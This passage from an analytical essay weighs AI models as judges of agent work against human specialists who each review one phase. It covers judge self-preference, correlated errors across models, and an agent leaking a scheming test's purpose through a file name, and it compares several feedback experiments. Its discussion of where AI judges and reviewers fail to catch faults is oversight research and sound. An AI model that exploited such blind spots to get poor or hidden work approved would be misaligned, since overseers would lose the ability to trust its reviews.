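The same work found that those stronger models overestimate their own accuracy, and that their judging gets worse by a larger margin on questions they answer wrongly themselves. This is a serious problem if the judge is the same model as the agent, or a close relative. In the enzyme study, an agent that chose a destructive temperature out of ignorance would probably approve it as a judge, and catching such faults is the main reason to hire an enzymologist.

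Models may also favour their own work. This is not always a bias, since a strong model's answer may be the best one. But *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it. Self-preference does most harm when the model's own work is poor, and even leading models can fall short of a professional standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

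Disguising who wrote the work can help. Feng found that some changes to the wording of answers made judges more accurate, though others did not. Using a judge from a different developer is another precaution, but it may not be enough, because different models can learn the same mistakes from similar training data. Repeated runs of the same model are even less independent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to be more correlated than human research because AI agents share weights, data and training processes, and the same should apply to AI judges.

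Human specialists have a related weakness. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents may make different mistakes from people, and that reviewers may struggle to spot them. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Specialists used to reviewing human work may not have seen similar mistakes, so the assumed catch rate of 85% could be too high for agents.

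Models may be able to judge some phases of a task before others. Hong and colleagues found that leading models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that require judgment. If the same is true of judging, a developer could replace the programmer with a model sooner than the person who decides whether a study answers the researcher's question. Either way, specialists would still need to check a random sample of the model's verdicts, including approvals, to learn which faults it misses.

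### Direct comparisons of split and whole feedback

A direct test would take the same agent trajectories and spend the same amount of money on two kinds of human feedback, one from specialists who each judge a phase and one from people who judge the whole. Several experiments come close, but none of them makes that comparison:

| Experiment | What it compared | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Daniels-Koch and Freedman | Competent raters and random raters | Human raters and separate phases |
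| Wu, Hu and colleagues | Feedback on separate kinds of error and overall preferences | Specialists and long agent tasks |
| *DynSTEER* | Review by stage and review of the whole trajectory | A different expert for each stage |
| Cobo and colleagues | Peer review with and without a statistician | Reviewers limited to one part |
| Fu and colleagues | Training with and without human guidance | Feedback divided by phase |

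The experiment by Fu and colleagues comes closest to the kind of task at issue, since its agents worked for many hours on AI research. Two annotators gave the guidance for 18 training tasks. They might look in every ten minutes while an agent was writing a training script, but only every six hours while the training ran. On 20 other tasks, the resulting model averaged 21.9 points out of 100, compared with 12.7 for a model trained without the guidance and 11.9 for the untrained model. (The paper's abstract puts the gain from guidance at 28%, but these scores imply 73%.)

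Filtering out individual bad actions before training helped as well as the guidance, and without it the score fell to 18.5. This detailed feedback on single actions supplemented human oversight of the whole run, but it came from rules and a language model. The experiment does not show whether a team of specialists would have given better guidance than the two annotators for the same money.
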